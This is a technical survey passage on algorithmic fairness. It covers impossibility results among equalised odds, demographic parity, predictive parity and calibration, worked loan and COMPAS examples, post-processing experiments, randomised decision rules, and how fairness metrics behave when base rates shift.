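| Equalised odds and demographic parity | T = F, so the rule is no better than a lottery |
| Equalised odds and predictive parity | F = 0, so every acceptance is correct (or T = 0, so every acceptance is wrong) |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | The group with the higher base rate has a lower T and usually a higher F |
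| All three | The rule accepts nobody |

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a stricter set of results, in which every pair of criteria conflicts unless the score is useless or perfect. The results are stricter because the paper's third criterion is sufficiency, which requires each score to correspond to the same success rate in both groups. For a yes/no rule, the success rate must therefore match among the rejected as well as among the accepted. If the selection rates also matched, the two groups' base rates would have to be equal. Predictive parity places no condition on the rejected, which allows the exceptions in the table.

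If base rates are equal, a rule that meets equalised odds and accepts at least one person meets all three criteria, because selection rate and PPV depend only on π, F and T. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that even then, no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. If the features of the two groups differ in any way, some further comparison between the groups will show a difference. That difference could be harmless, so the theorem does not imply that every classifier is unfair.

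### The loan example

The two groups of loan applicants from the credit section show how large these gaps can be. The lender used randomisation to give both groups a false positive rate of 0.28 and a true positive rate of 0.68. Suppose that 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B would repay.

The lender approves 48 per cent of A and 36 per cent of B. The 12-point gap is the 30-point base-rate gap multiplied by T − F, which is 0.40. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.75, below the four-fifths that US regulators use as a rule of thumb in hiring. PPV is 71 per cent in A and 38 per cent in B, so most loans in B go to people who default. A loan officer who noticed this would have reason to distrust approvals in B, even though the rule passes an equalised-odds audit.

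Suppose the lender instead wants equal selection rates and equal PPVs. It could apply a strict threshold to B's scores, giving B a false positive rate of 0.05 and a true positive rate of 0.25. It would then approve 9 per cent of B, and 56 per cent of those borrowers would repay. To match both figures, A must have a false positive rate of 0.08 and a true positive rate of only 0.10.

The model can do far better than that for A, with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10. To lower A's results to that level, the lender could approve 11.6 per cent of the people the model accepts and 7.6 per cent of those it rejects, which is close to approving people at random. Of 500 people in A who would repay, 50 would get loans. At the same false positive rate, the lender could have approved at least 240 of them by following the model's acceptances more often.

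A laxer policy for B makes the result even worse. If B stays at (0.28, 0.68), A has to be at (0.45, 0.27), where people who would default are more likely to get a loan than people who would repay. The lender would have to favour applicants its model rejects. In general, A's results are no better than random unless the shared PPV is above A's base rate, which is 50 per cent here.

An auditor who checked only selection rates and PPVs would pass both lenders, but reporting F and T for each group would reveal the problem.

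### How close is close enough?

These proofs all concern exact equality, which few auditors would insist on. The size of the conflict depends on the gap in base rates and the classifier's accuracy.

Equalising error rates would bring COMPAS close to demographic parity but take it further from predictive parity. If black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, 38 per cent of them would have a high-risk label, against 35 per cent of white defendants. The selection gap would fall from 24 points to 3 or 4. The gap in PPV would widen, with a PPV of 70 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

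The selection-rate formula gives a rough limit for the first pair of criteria. Suppose T, F and the selection rate may each differ between groups by at most ε. Differences in T and F can offset at most ε of the selection gap caused by base rates, and a gap of up to ε may remain, so the base-rate gap multiplied by T − F can be at most 2ε. With a tolerance of five points and the lender's 30-point gap in base rates, T − F can be at most 0.33, which rules out B's 0.40. With the 12-point gap in the COMPAS data, the limit is 0.83, and COMPAS is well within it at under 0.3.

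Bell, Bynum and colleagues studied this question in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), including the harder case of PPV. They argue that practitioners often accept gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points, depending on the use. For given base rates and tolerances, they mapped which combinations of error rates keep every gap within tolerance. Even with small tolerances and moderate differences in base rates, many combinations kept F, T and PPV nearly equal across groups. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. Suitable models were often easier to find when resources such as loans or interviews were scarce.

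This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the base rates must get closer to equal or the prediction closer to perfect. Their theorem does not settle whether base rates 12 points apart count as approximately equal at a tolerance of five points.

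However, the gaps within the tolerance must run in a particular direction, because PPVs can be close only if the ratio of T to F is lower in the group with the higher base rate. If white defendants kept their published rates, and black defendants had a false positive rate of 28.4 per cent and a true positive rate of 47.3 per cent, the groups would be within five points of each other on F, T, PPV and selection rate. But the score would be worse for black defendants on both kinds of error, as it was for group A under exact parity. An auditor who allows a tolerance should therefore report which group each gap disadvantages.

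*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a post-processing method, developed at LinkedIn, that searches for such compromises directly. It looks for the best rule that violates each of the three criteria by at most a small amount. In experiments, it improved fairness on the different criteria at once, with little loss of performance. How small the violations can be still depends on the base rates, which post-processing cannot change.

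### Keeping calibration and relaxing the rest

Courts have a reason to want calibrated scores, because a judge who knows that a risk score of 0.6 means different things for black and white defendants has an incentive to take race into account. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibration is compatible with one condition from equalised odds, such as equal average scores among negatives or an equal weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Calibrated scores can meet two different conditions only if prediction is perfect, as in the original theorem.

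One method makes the score less informative for the group it serves better. For a random share of that group, it replaces each person's score with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because a random sample of the group has positive outcomes at that rate.

Suppose that negatives have an average score of 0.15 in a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, and 0.10 in a group with a base rate of 20 per cent. Replacing a random half of the second group's scores with 0.20 raises its average among negatives to 0.15, which closes the gap of 0.05. But it also lowers that group's average among positives from 0.60 to 0.40, while the first group's stays at 0.85, so the gap among positives widens from 0.25 to 0.45.

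Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative has lower error, provided that the original scores cannot be improved. They were unhappy with their own solution because it makes predictions worse for one group to match the other, and it withholds information about people chosen at random. They thought most practitioners would object to that in medicine or criminal justice.

Results varied across three datasets. On census data, the method equalised false negatives between men and women but widened the gap in false positives. On heart disease data, it added little error because the weighted errors for middle-aged and older patients were already close. On COMPAS, it was impossible to equalise false positives. Even giving every white defendant the same score, the white base rate, would have left white non-reoffenders with a lower average score than black non-reoffenders. The researchers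 concluded that better predictions for black defendants would help most in such a case.

Another option is to leave some cases undecided. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) start with a calibrated score and pass some people to another decision maker, such as a judge or a parole board. They choose these people at random, with probabilities that depend on score and group, so that the remaining people in both groups have the same distribution of scores. Any single threshold then gives both groups the same F, T and PPV, and the same success rate among the rejected.

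This works because the remaining people in each group also have the same base rate. Under calibration a group's base rate is its average score, so matching the groups' scores matches their base rates, and the impossibility results no longer apply. Those results still apply to the whole process, including the cases that someone else decides.

On the COMPAS data, Canetti and colleagues had to defer about 36 per cent of all decisions when they deferred only those about black defendants, and about 25 per cent when they deferred only those about white defendants or an equal share from each group. Most deferrals were at the extremes of the scale, where predictions were relatively certain, whereas the usual practice is to refer doubtful cases to a person.

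A deferral can also harm the person deferred, for instance if a defendant stays in jail until a further hearing. The matched rates don't measure how fairly the second decision maker treats the people whose cases it receives. An auditor would also need outcomes for the deferred cases and the share of each group that the system deferred.

### One threshold for everyone

Some researchers reject equal error rates as a goal. Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues made an influential case in 2017 for applying the same threshold of calibrated risk to everyone. If detention is justified only above some level of risk, that level depends on the harm done by crime and by detention, not on the person's group. Separate thresholds would mean releasing some people while detaining others who are less dangerous. Applying the same risk threshold to every borrower also gives the maximum-profit lending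 policy in the credit score study.

Unequal error rates alone are weak evidence that a decision maker has applied a double standard. Suppose a calibrated score has only two levels, 20 per cent and 60 per cent, and a court detains everyone at 60. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second are at the higher level. PPV is 60 per cent in both groups, but F is 33 per cent in the first group and 11 per cent in the second, and T is 75 per cent in the first and 43 per cent in the second. This pattern resembles the COMPAS figures, although the court applies the same standard to everyone.

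One reply is that a single threshold does not deliver predictive parity either. Canetti and colleagues showed that it generally fails to equalise PPV, because people above the threshold may be far above it in one group and barely above it in another. Its defenders can therefore argue that it treats people of equal risk equally, but not that the resulting label means the same for both groups.

A more serious objection is that calibration is a weak safeguard. The method of Pleiss and colleagues shows that a developer can discard information about one group and still have a calibrated score. A lender could deliberately give every applicant from a poor district the district's average risk, then refuse them all under the common threshold. Careless prediction can have the same effect. Checking F and T for each group would often reveal the problem, because a score that doesn't distinguish between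 people in a group will misclassify many of them.

Chouldechova's point about punishment also still applies. A false positive harms a person who would not have reoffended, however the court chose its threshold. In the two-level example, such people are three times as likely to be detained if they belong to the first group. The moral disagreement underlying the COMPAS dispute is about whether this is an injustice or an unfortunate result of imperfect information, and the theorems do not resolve it.

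Whether a single threshold is fair also depends on the outcome data. COMPAS scores are approximately calibrated to arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a black defendant is less likely to commit a crime than a white defendant with the same score, and a common threshold holds the black defendant to a stricter standard. Equalised odds does not correct this, because it defines false positives by the same arrest records.

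## Census predictions: accuracy, rival methods and coin flips

Post-processing a finished score is the simplest way to equalise error rates. For years most researchers assumed that more elaborate methods would lose less accuracy, and hundreds of papers proposed alternatives. Preprocessing methods alter the training data, and in-processing methods build the fairness requirement into the training itself. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether these methods do any better than post-processing. Hardt co-invented the original post-processing method and has a stake in the answer, but the pair published their code and the results for every model.

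### Eleven thousand models

Most of the data came from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. Cruz and Hardt used it to predict income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, change of address and employment. They ran each of these five tasks twice, once with the four largest racial groups and once with only the two largest, which made ten tests on datasets of 0.6 million to 2.3 million records. An eleventh test used 49,075 records from a medical survey to predict who would use health services at least ten times a year.

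For each test, the researchers trained 1,000 models, 50 from each of 20 combinations of methods. Four combinations were ordinary learning methods with no fairness requirement, such as logistic regression and gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The other 16 paired an ordinary method with one of five fairness methods. The researchers varied the settings at random within each combination, to give each rival a better chance of being tested with settings that suited it.

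Earlier comparisons were unreliable for two reasons. Researchers usually required post-processing to achieve exact equality while allowing rival methods a small gap, and they often compared methods whose underlying models were not equally good. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the second problem by "unprocessing" the models.

Suppose an ordinary model is 80 per cent accurate with a gap of 0.30 between groups' error rates, and a fairness-trained model is 77 per cent accurate with a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing keeps the fairness-trained model's scores but drops the fairness requirement, choosing whatever cutoff in each group gives the highest accuracy. If the model then reaches only 79 per cent, its scores are worse than the ordinary model's. Cruz and Hardt's hypothesis was that the ordinary model would then also win at a gap of 0.05, once someone post-processed it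 to that level. (Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model. Its scores are roughly calibrated within each group, so the most accurate cutoff is about the same for everyone.)

In each test they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate, regardless of fairness. They post-processed that model to fairness tolerances spaced 0.01 apart and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on held-out data. In all 11 tests, the post-processed model was at least as accurate as any of the original models at every level of fairness, within 95 per cent confidence intervals.

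On three of the five census tasks with four groups, however, a fairness method had helped to produce the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to such methods sometimes leading to better scores, perhaps because some of them use far more computing time. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as gradient boosting alone, whereas finding the post-processing thresholds usually took a few seconds. The practical advice is therefore to get the most accurate scores available, from any source, and then set the thresholds. Post-processing a single mediocre model is not guaranteed to work as well.

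The medical survey gave the weakest evidence because its confidence intervals were wide. The census data all came from one year, so those tests don't show whether the results would hold for later populations with different base rates.

The thresholds also have to work for people whose data wasn't used to choose them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's post-processing tool in eight evaluations on tabular data, fitting the thresholds on the training data. Where the original gap in selection rates was above 0.2, the tool reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. Where the gap was below 0.05, it increased the disparity in 3 of 4. All five failures in the high-gap cases became improvements when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data.

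### Approximate equalised odds

To compare methods at the same tolerance, Cruz and Hardt needed the best thresholds for groups whose error rates may differ by up to ε. With a tolerance, the groups no longer have to share one point. Each has its own, which can lie anywhere in its own hull, and every pair of groups a and b must satisfy

|F_a − F_b| ≤ ε and |T_a − T_b| ≤ ε.

The expected loss to minimise is the same as for exact equalised odds, except that T and F are now weighted averages over the groups. T is the average of the groups' true positive rates, weighted by each group's share of all positives, and F is the average of their false positive rates, weighted by each group's share of all negatives.

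This is again a linear program, because the loss is a weighted sum, the tolerances are linear inequalities, and a hull drawn from a finite dataset is a polygon. Setting ε to 0 gives exact equalised odds, and setting it to 1 removes the requirement, which is unprocessing. As in the exact version, the groups' base rates affect the loss but not the limits on the gaps.

### When post-processing fails

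Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting a nearly ideal score gives a nearly optimal result, so the census findings have some support in theory. But in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case where post-processing does no better than chance, although an accurate and fair classifier exists.

Suppose half of all loan applicants would repay, and the lender knows each applicant's group and whether their bank record is good. Members of one group nearly always repay and members of the other nearly always default, so predicting from the group alone is right 95 per cent of the time. Predicting from the bank record alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and the record is equally reliable in both groups.

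The most accurate yes/no model uses only the group. When the two clues disagree, the group is more often right, so the bank record never changes the verdict. This model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so post-processing, which uses only the verdict and the group, cannot tell repayers from defaulters within a group. The only way to equalise the error rates is to accept everyone with the same probability, which is wrong half the time. A lender that used the bank record alone would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, with F = 0.10 and T = 0.90 in both groups.

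Post-processing a full score would have avoided this failure, because the score keeps information that the yes/no model discarded. In the group that usually repays, the true probability of repayment is 99 per cent with a good bank record and 68 per cent with a bad one. In the other group, the figures are 32 per cent and under 1 per cent. Cutoffs of 90 per cent for the first group and 20 per cent for the second would reproduce the decision based on the bank record.

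However, using a score does not always help. In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, the developer must use a simple model, such as one with a single feature. The best such model uses group membership, so its score also contains no information about the bank record. Woodworth and colleagues concluded that developers need to consider fairness during training.

Their own remedy still ends with post-processing. They train a model under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then correct it with group-specific probabilities on the other half. If the first step has worked, the correction adds little error. Removing a remaining gap of 0.03 raises the error rate by at most three percentage points. Adding the correction is also more reliable than training alone, because a complex model can satisfy the constraint on its training data and violate it elsewhere, while the correction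 fits only four numbers. However, the first step is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class of models, so developers have to use approximations.

Cruz and Hardt acknowledge these counterexamples but found none among their 11,000 models. They suggest that gradient boosting produces nearly ideal scores on tabular data, where each person is a row of recorded facts. That is plausible but hard to check, and they did not test images or text.

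### Text, images and language models

Group thresholds are harder to use on text and images, because the decision maker often doesn't know which group a case belongs to. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a Google study, examined classifiers that detect toxic online comments. When the researchers asked the language model PaLM 2 whether each comment was toxic, its false positive rate was 89 per cent higher for the Muslim group than for the Christian group, and 48 per cent higher for the Jewish group. Asking the model to be fair in the prompt did not solve the problem.

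The study also trained classifiers on the model's internal representation of each comment. For these, in-processing generally gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than post-processing. This does not directly contradict Cruz and Hardt, because the study used a different post-processing method. The researchers needed a method that works without group labels, so instead of group thresholds they used a second trained model that adjusts the first one's predictions. In-processing was not possible for the classifiers that relied on prompts alone, since it requires training.

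Developers who use a commercial language model usually can't retrain it. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, asked such models multiple-choice questions about each person's likely outcome and likely group, and used the answers' probabilities as inputs to a small fair classifier. They tested GPT-4o and three open models on three tabular and two text datasets. With little training data, the method did better than fair classifiers trained on the models' internal representations or on the raw tables. This shows that correcting outputs can work well without access to the model. However, the small classifier used both in-processing and post-processing algorithms, so the result is not evidence for group thresholds in particular.

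Other recent work suggests that the two approaches may differ little. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits an in-processing method into two steps, first training for performance alone and then adjusting the predictions for fairness. The adjusted models matched the in-processing originals almost exactly. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested a combination much like the one Woodworth and colleagues recommend, training with a fairness requirement and then post-processing. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used separately. That experiment also used only tabular data, because group labels are difficult to build into image datasets. It is still unknown whether group thresholds match rival methods on images and text.

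### The objection to coin flips

Besides reducing accuracy, post-processing can make decisions arbitrary. In the lending example, the lender matches group A's error rates to group B's by accepting a random fifth of the A applicants its model rejects. Two of these applicants could have identical files, yet only one might get a loan. The lender could explain why both were in the draw, but could give no reason for their different outcomes.

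The draw also gives refused applicants in A a reason to apply again. If each application gets a fresh draw and they all keep applying, up to three times in total, 49 per cent of those the model rejects eventually get a loan. A's false positive rate rises from 0.28 to 0.54 and its true positive rate from 0.68 to 0.80. B's rates do not change, because the lender uses no randomness there, so the rule satisfies equalised odds for each application but not for each person.

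Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. In an early test, Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, counted the people whose decision would change if only their group changed. Equalised-odds post-processing sometimes increased that number. The researchers proposed changing the decisions of disadvantaged people who seemed likely to be affected, instead of people chosen at random. Their method needs no coin flips, but it aims for similar selection rates across groups, so it does not guarantee equalised odds.

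Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined the coin flips using the same credit data as Hardt and colleagues. On a scale of 0 to 100, their equalised-odds rule gave every white applicant who scored from 25 up to 50 a 50 per cent chance of a loan. Someone at 25 had the same chance as someone at 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. Someone at 24.5 had no chance, although their risk was only 3 per cent higher than at 25.

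They also objected that some probabilities of acceptance were possible in only one group. Black applicants between their group's two cutoffs had a 97.2 per cent chance of acceptance, which no white applicant could have. Small and colleagues proposed a further criterion, equalised individual odds, which requires any probability of acceptance that is possible in one group to be possible in every other.

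Their solution replaces the flat probability between the cutoffs with a curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a higher score never means a lower chance. They tried four curve shapes and searched for cutoffs that equalise error rates under each. On the credit data, a white applicant with a score of 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25. They also tested the method on COMPAS, with four groups defined by race and sex. On both datasets, accuracy stayed within 0.03 percentage points of the flat rule's, and the remaining gaps in error rates were below 0.0003.

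This makes the randomness more sensible with almost no loss of accuracy, but some sharp changes remain. On one of the curves for black applicants, the chance of a loan rises from zero to 93 per cent within about four and a half points. The solution also fails the researchers' new criterion when all four racial groups are included, because Hispanic applicants have a single cutoff. Their chance of a loan is always zero or 100 per cent, while applicants in other groups can have any chance in between. Two people with the same score can also still get different decisions.

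### Removing the coin

The simplest reply is to accept a small gap between groups, which lets a group with a good ROC curve move back towards that curve. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 0.05 is enough to put every group on the edge of the hull of its own ROC curve, and the best rule no longer uses coin flips.

The tolerance needed to do without the coin depends on how far apart the curves are. If the lender leaves group B at (0.28, 0.68), a tolerance of 0.05 lets it move A to (0.23, 0.73). More of A's qualified applicants get loans and fewer of its defaulters do, but A is still below its curve, so the lender still needs some randomness. Assuming that A's curve is straight between its strict and lax thresholds, a tolerance of about 0.07 lets the lender replace the coin with an ordinary cutoff for A, at (0.21, 0.75). The lender then classifies A's applicants more accurately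 than B's, with each error rate about seven percentage points lower.

A rule without randomness sometimes cannot equalise odds, even within a reasonable tolerance. If a sample contains two positives in one group and three in the other, such a rule can have a true positive rate of 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The rates match only if the rule accepts all the positives or none. Larger populations have the same problem when the data divide people into only a few categories. In one such example, *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) reports that the fairest deterministic classifier had a gap of 0.34, compared with 0.03 for a randomised classifier of similar accuracy.

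Richer data make randomness easier to avoid. Xian and colleagues point out that, under mild continuity conditions, the best fair rule is deterministic. Their rules use several predicted probabilities for each person, which can distinguish people who would have the same score if only one were used.

### Making the draw repeatable

A decision maker who needs to randomise can still give the same person the same decision every time. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, analysed a method that uses a hash function, a formula that turns a person's data into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same data. The person is accepted if the number falls within their probability of acceptance. Over many people, the results stay close to those of coin flips, so the group error rates hardly change, and applying again with the same data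 can't change the decision.

The weakness is that similar people can still get very different numbers. Wu and colleagues proved that the method can be almost as unfair to similar people as assigning every decision at random. The method may also be open to manipulation, because if the number depends on the details of the application, an applicant could change something trivial to get a new number. Basing the number on a permanent identifier for each person would prevent that.

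They also considered drawing one number for everyone. People with similar probabilities then nearly always get the same answer, but the overall results vary much more. In the lender's case, all the A applicants whom the model rejects have the same 20 per cent chance of acceptance, so a single draw would accept all of them or none. A's operating point would be (1, 1) or (0.10, 0.60), and neither matches B's. Equalised odds would hold on average over repeated draws, but not among the people who actually applied.

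Wu and colleagues therefore designed a compromise in which similar people are likely, but not certain, to share a number. It keeps the overall results close to the original rule's with only a modest loss of individual fairness. The decision maker has to define which people count as similar, and that choice may be controversial.

Software does not always make the draw repeatable by default. Narla found that identical runs of Fairlearn's tool gave different results because the code had not set the tool's own random seed (the starting number for its random draws). Setting the seed made whole runs repeatable. That is enough to reproduce an experiment, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that a person who applies again in a different batch will get the same answer.

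### Lotteries as a form of fairness

Some writers think randomness can make decisions fairer. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them ignores the other's claim. A lottery respects both claims by giving each patient a chance. If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome would give that patient a better chance of getting the kidney, but wouldn't guarantee it.

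Jain and colleagues add two reasons for lotteries that apply to predictions. First, predictions are uncertain. In a census income dataset, 95 per cent of people have recorded features that occur among both high and low earners, so a strict ranking is more precise than the data justify. Second, the same people may be excluded repeatedly. Over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software, and if they all rank applicants in the same way, they may all refuse the same people. Independent lotteries would give those applicants a chance of being accepted by at least one company.

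These are good arguments for some lotteries, but they give little support to the one that equalised odds produces. Broome's theory requires stronger claims to have better chances, whereas the usual rule gives everyone between the two cutoffs the same chance and people below the lower cutoff none. The rising curves of Small and colleagues fit the theory better. The lender also uses a lottery only for group A, where the lender's predictions are more accurate, so uncertainty cannot be the reason for it. The argument about claims applies to scarce goods that people want. Nobody has a claim to a high-risk label, so that argument gives a court no reason to assign one by lot.

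## A controlled change of base rates: what transfers

Suppose an auditor confirms that a lender's error rates match across groups, and over the next year the repayment rate rises in one group and falls in another. Whether the error rates still match depends on what else has changed. Asiaee and Aryan worked out the simplest case, in which only the base rates change. In their example, a hospital trains a model on records from 2019 and equalises its error rates, then finds in 2023 that the disease has become much more common in one group.

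They call this group-conditional prior probability shift, or group-wise prior shift for short. If X stands for a person's features, meaning everything the model reads, the assumption is that

P_new(X | Y = y, A = a) = P_old(X | Y = y, A = a), for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1,

while each group's base rate π may take any new value. This year's repayers in a group then have the same mix of incomes and payment histories as last year's repayers in that group, and the same goes for defaulters. It is as if the lender kept two boxes of files for each group, one of repayers and one of defaulters, and changed only how many files it drew from each.

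The assumption is more plausible when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, than when the features cause the outcome. It held in the hypothetical lending world where a borrower's record reflected whether they would repay, but not in the one where wealth determined repayment.

### Why the error rates stay the same

Let r(s, a) be the probability that the rule accepts a person in group a whose score is s. It is always 0 or 1 under an ordinary threshold, and can lie in between under a randomised one. A group's true positive rate is the average of r over its positives:

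T_a = average of r(S, a) among people with Y = 1 and A = a.

The score S is calculated from the features. If the positives in a group have the same distribution of features as before, they also have the same distribution of scores, so the average of r is the same. Likewise, F is unchanged if the distribution of features among people with Y = 0 is the same as before, and neither calculation uses the base rate.

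Each group therefore keeps its own F and T, so the gap between the groups' rates stays the same, whether it was zero or three points. Asiaee and Aryan proved this for ordinary thresholds. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, reached the same conclusion for rules that may also accept people by chance. Randomising makes no difference because the probability of acceptance depends only on the person's score and group.

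The lender also has to keep the rule unchanged. If it has money for a fixed number of loans and raises its cutoffs when more good applicants arrive, F and T will both fall. If loan officers overrule the coin flip after meeting an applicant, acceptance depends on things the score does not include, and the proof no longer applies.

### How selection rates and PPV move

If F and T stay fixed, changing a group's base rate π by d changes its selection rate, F + π(T − F), by d(T − F). In the loan example, T − F is 0.40 in both groups after randomisation. Suppose A's base rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent and B's falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

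| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Selection rate | 48% | 52% | 36% | 32% |
| PPV | 71% | 78% | 38% | 21% |
| Wrong decisions | 30.0% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 28.4% |

Equalised odds still holds exactly, but the ratio of the two selection rates falls from 0.75 to 0.62. Nearly four in five loans in group B now go to people who default. An auditor who rechecked only the error rates would find no change, and a lender who tracked only accuracy would see almost none.

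PPV is easiest to follow in terms of odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability. Rearranging the formula for PPV gives

PPV/(1 − PPV) = π/(1 − π) × T/F.

Since T/F is fixed at 2.43, the odds that an accepted applicant repays change in proportion to the group's base-rate odds. In A, a ten-point rise in the base rate increases the base-rate odds from 1 to 1.5. In B, a ten-point fall reduces them from 0.25 to 0.11, which is a larger proportional change. PPV therefore rises by 8 points in A and falls by 17 in B.

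A lender whose rule meets demographic parity would lose it under most such changes. Parity survives only if the two selection rates move by the same amount:

(π_a′ − π_a)(T_a − F_a) = (π_b′ − π_b)(T_b − F_b),

where π′ is the new base rate. Asiaee and Aryan use this equation to prove that a useful classifier cannot meet demographic parity both before and after a change unless the changes in base rates happen to balance in this way.

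In a remark, they describe the exception more loosely, as base rates that change in the same proportion, but such a change preserves parity only if the two groups have the same false positive rate. Suppose one group has a base rate of 50 per cent, F = 0.10 and T = 0.60, and another has a base rate of 20 per cent, F = 0.25 and T = 0.75. Both have a selection rate of 35 per cent. If both base rates rise by a fifth, to 60 and 24 per cent, the selection rates become 40 and 37 per cent. If both base rates instead rise by ten percentage points, both selection rates become 40 per cent, because T − F is 0.50 in both groups.

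Predictive parity has a different exception. By the odds formula, equal PPVs stay equal only if the base-rate odds change by the same factor in both groups. For example, doubling the odds in both groups raises base rates of 50 and 20 per cent to 67 and 33 per cent. Except in special cases, a change that preserves one of these two parities breaks the other.

### The best operating point moves

Group-wise prior shift leaves each group's ROC curve unchanged, so the lender can still choose from the same common points. But the cost of each point depends on the base rate, so a different point may now have the lowest cost.

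At the lender's current point, the error rate is 0.32π + 0.28(1 − π), where π is the base rate among all applicants. Refusing everyone gives an error rate of π. The two rates are equal when π is about 29 per cent. Below that level, if both kinds of mistake count equally, the best rule that satisfies equalised odds is to refuse everyone.

If A and B are the same size, the overall base rate is 35 per cent both before and after the change, so the lender has no reason to change its rule. If two-thirds of the applicants belong to B, the overall base rate falls from 30 to 27 per cent, and refusing everyone becomes the cheapest option. That rule would pass an equalised-odds audit, but no applicant would get a loan. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes how accuracy becomes a poor guide as one class becomes rare, because always predicting the more common class can be right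 99.9 per cent of the time. A lender who finds the result absurd should reconsider the assumption that the two mistakes cost the same.

With a full score, the best point usually moves more gradually, towards stricter cutoffs when positives become rarer. In either case, if the shift has not changed the ROC curves, the lender can redo the optimisation with the old curves and the new base rates, without waiting for new borrowers to repay or default.

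### What the experiments tested

Asiaee and Aryan first tested their formulas on synthetic data. They created two groups and drew each person's two features from a normal distribution that depended on the person's group and outcome. They trained classifiers on data where the two groups had base rates of 30 and 50 per cent, then varied those rates from 10 and 70 per cent to 70 and 10 per cent.

The equalised-odds gap, defined as the difference in T plus the difference in F, stayed at about 0.03 throughout. The gap in selection rates ranged from near zero, where the base rates matched, to more than 0.2 at the largest shift. The gap in PPV followed a curve. Predictions that used only the old estimates of F and T closely matched all the results.

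They then used the Adult dataset, about 48,000 census records with income as the outcome and sex as the group. To change the base rates, they resampled people within each combination of sex and income. The original classifier had a selection gap of 0.149 with base rates of 20 and 25 per cent, 0.189 with 15 and 40 per cent, and 0.216 with 8 and 45 per cent. If F and T had been equal across groups, base rates five points apart could have produced a selection gap of at most 0.05, so most of the 0.149 must have come from unequal error rates, which no change in base rates would remove.

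Both experiments satisfy the assumption by design. The researchers held the feature distributions fixed in the invented data and preserved them by resampling in the census data, so F and T could change only by chance. The experiments show that the formulas work and that sampling noise is manageable, but they are not evidence that base rates change this way in real populations.

### Estimating base rates without outcomes

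Under group-wise prior shift, a lender can estimate the new base rates before it knows who will repay. It needs the old F and T and the new selection rate, which it can count straight away. Solving the selection-rate formula for the base rate gives

π′ = (new selection rate − F) / (T − F).

For B, this gives (0.32 − 0.28)/0.40, or 10 per cent, which is the correct base rate. But the estimate is sensitive to noise because dividing by a T − F of 0.40 turns an error of two percentage points in the selection rate into one of five points in the estimated base rate.

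*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) analyses a broader family of these estimators, which can use average scores instead of yes/no verdicts. The method moves any estimate below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit. Accuracy depends on the smaller of the two samples, the old one with outcomes and the new one without, so collecting data on more new applicants eventually stops helping if the old sample is small. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, about 500 new people per group were enough to bring the selection gap below 0.05.

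Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates in a three-step correction. They first estimate each group's new base rate, either with the formula above or with an iterative method that alternates between updating people's probabilities and averaging them to get a new base rate. Next they multiply each person's odds of a positive outcome by the group's new base-rate odds divided by its old ones. If B's base rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, an applicant's 50 per cent probability of repaying becomes 31 per cent. Finally, they pick the selection rate with the lowest estimated error and set each group's cutoff so that every group is selected at that rate.

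The test used synthetic data in which one group's base rate rose from 30 to 50 per cent and the other's fell from 50 to 30 per cent.

| Rule after the change | Accuracy | Selection gap | Equalised-odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, unchanged | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New cutoffs, uncorrected probabilities | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| New cutoffs, corrected probabilities | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

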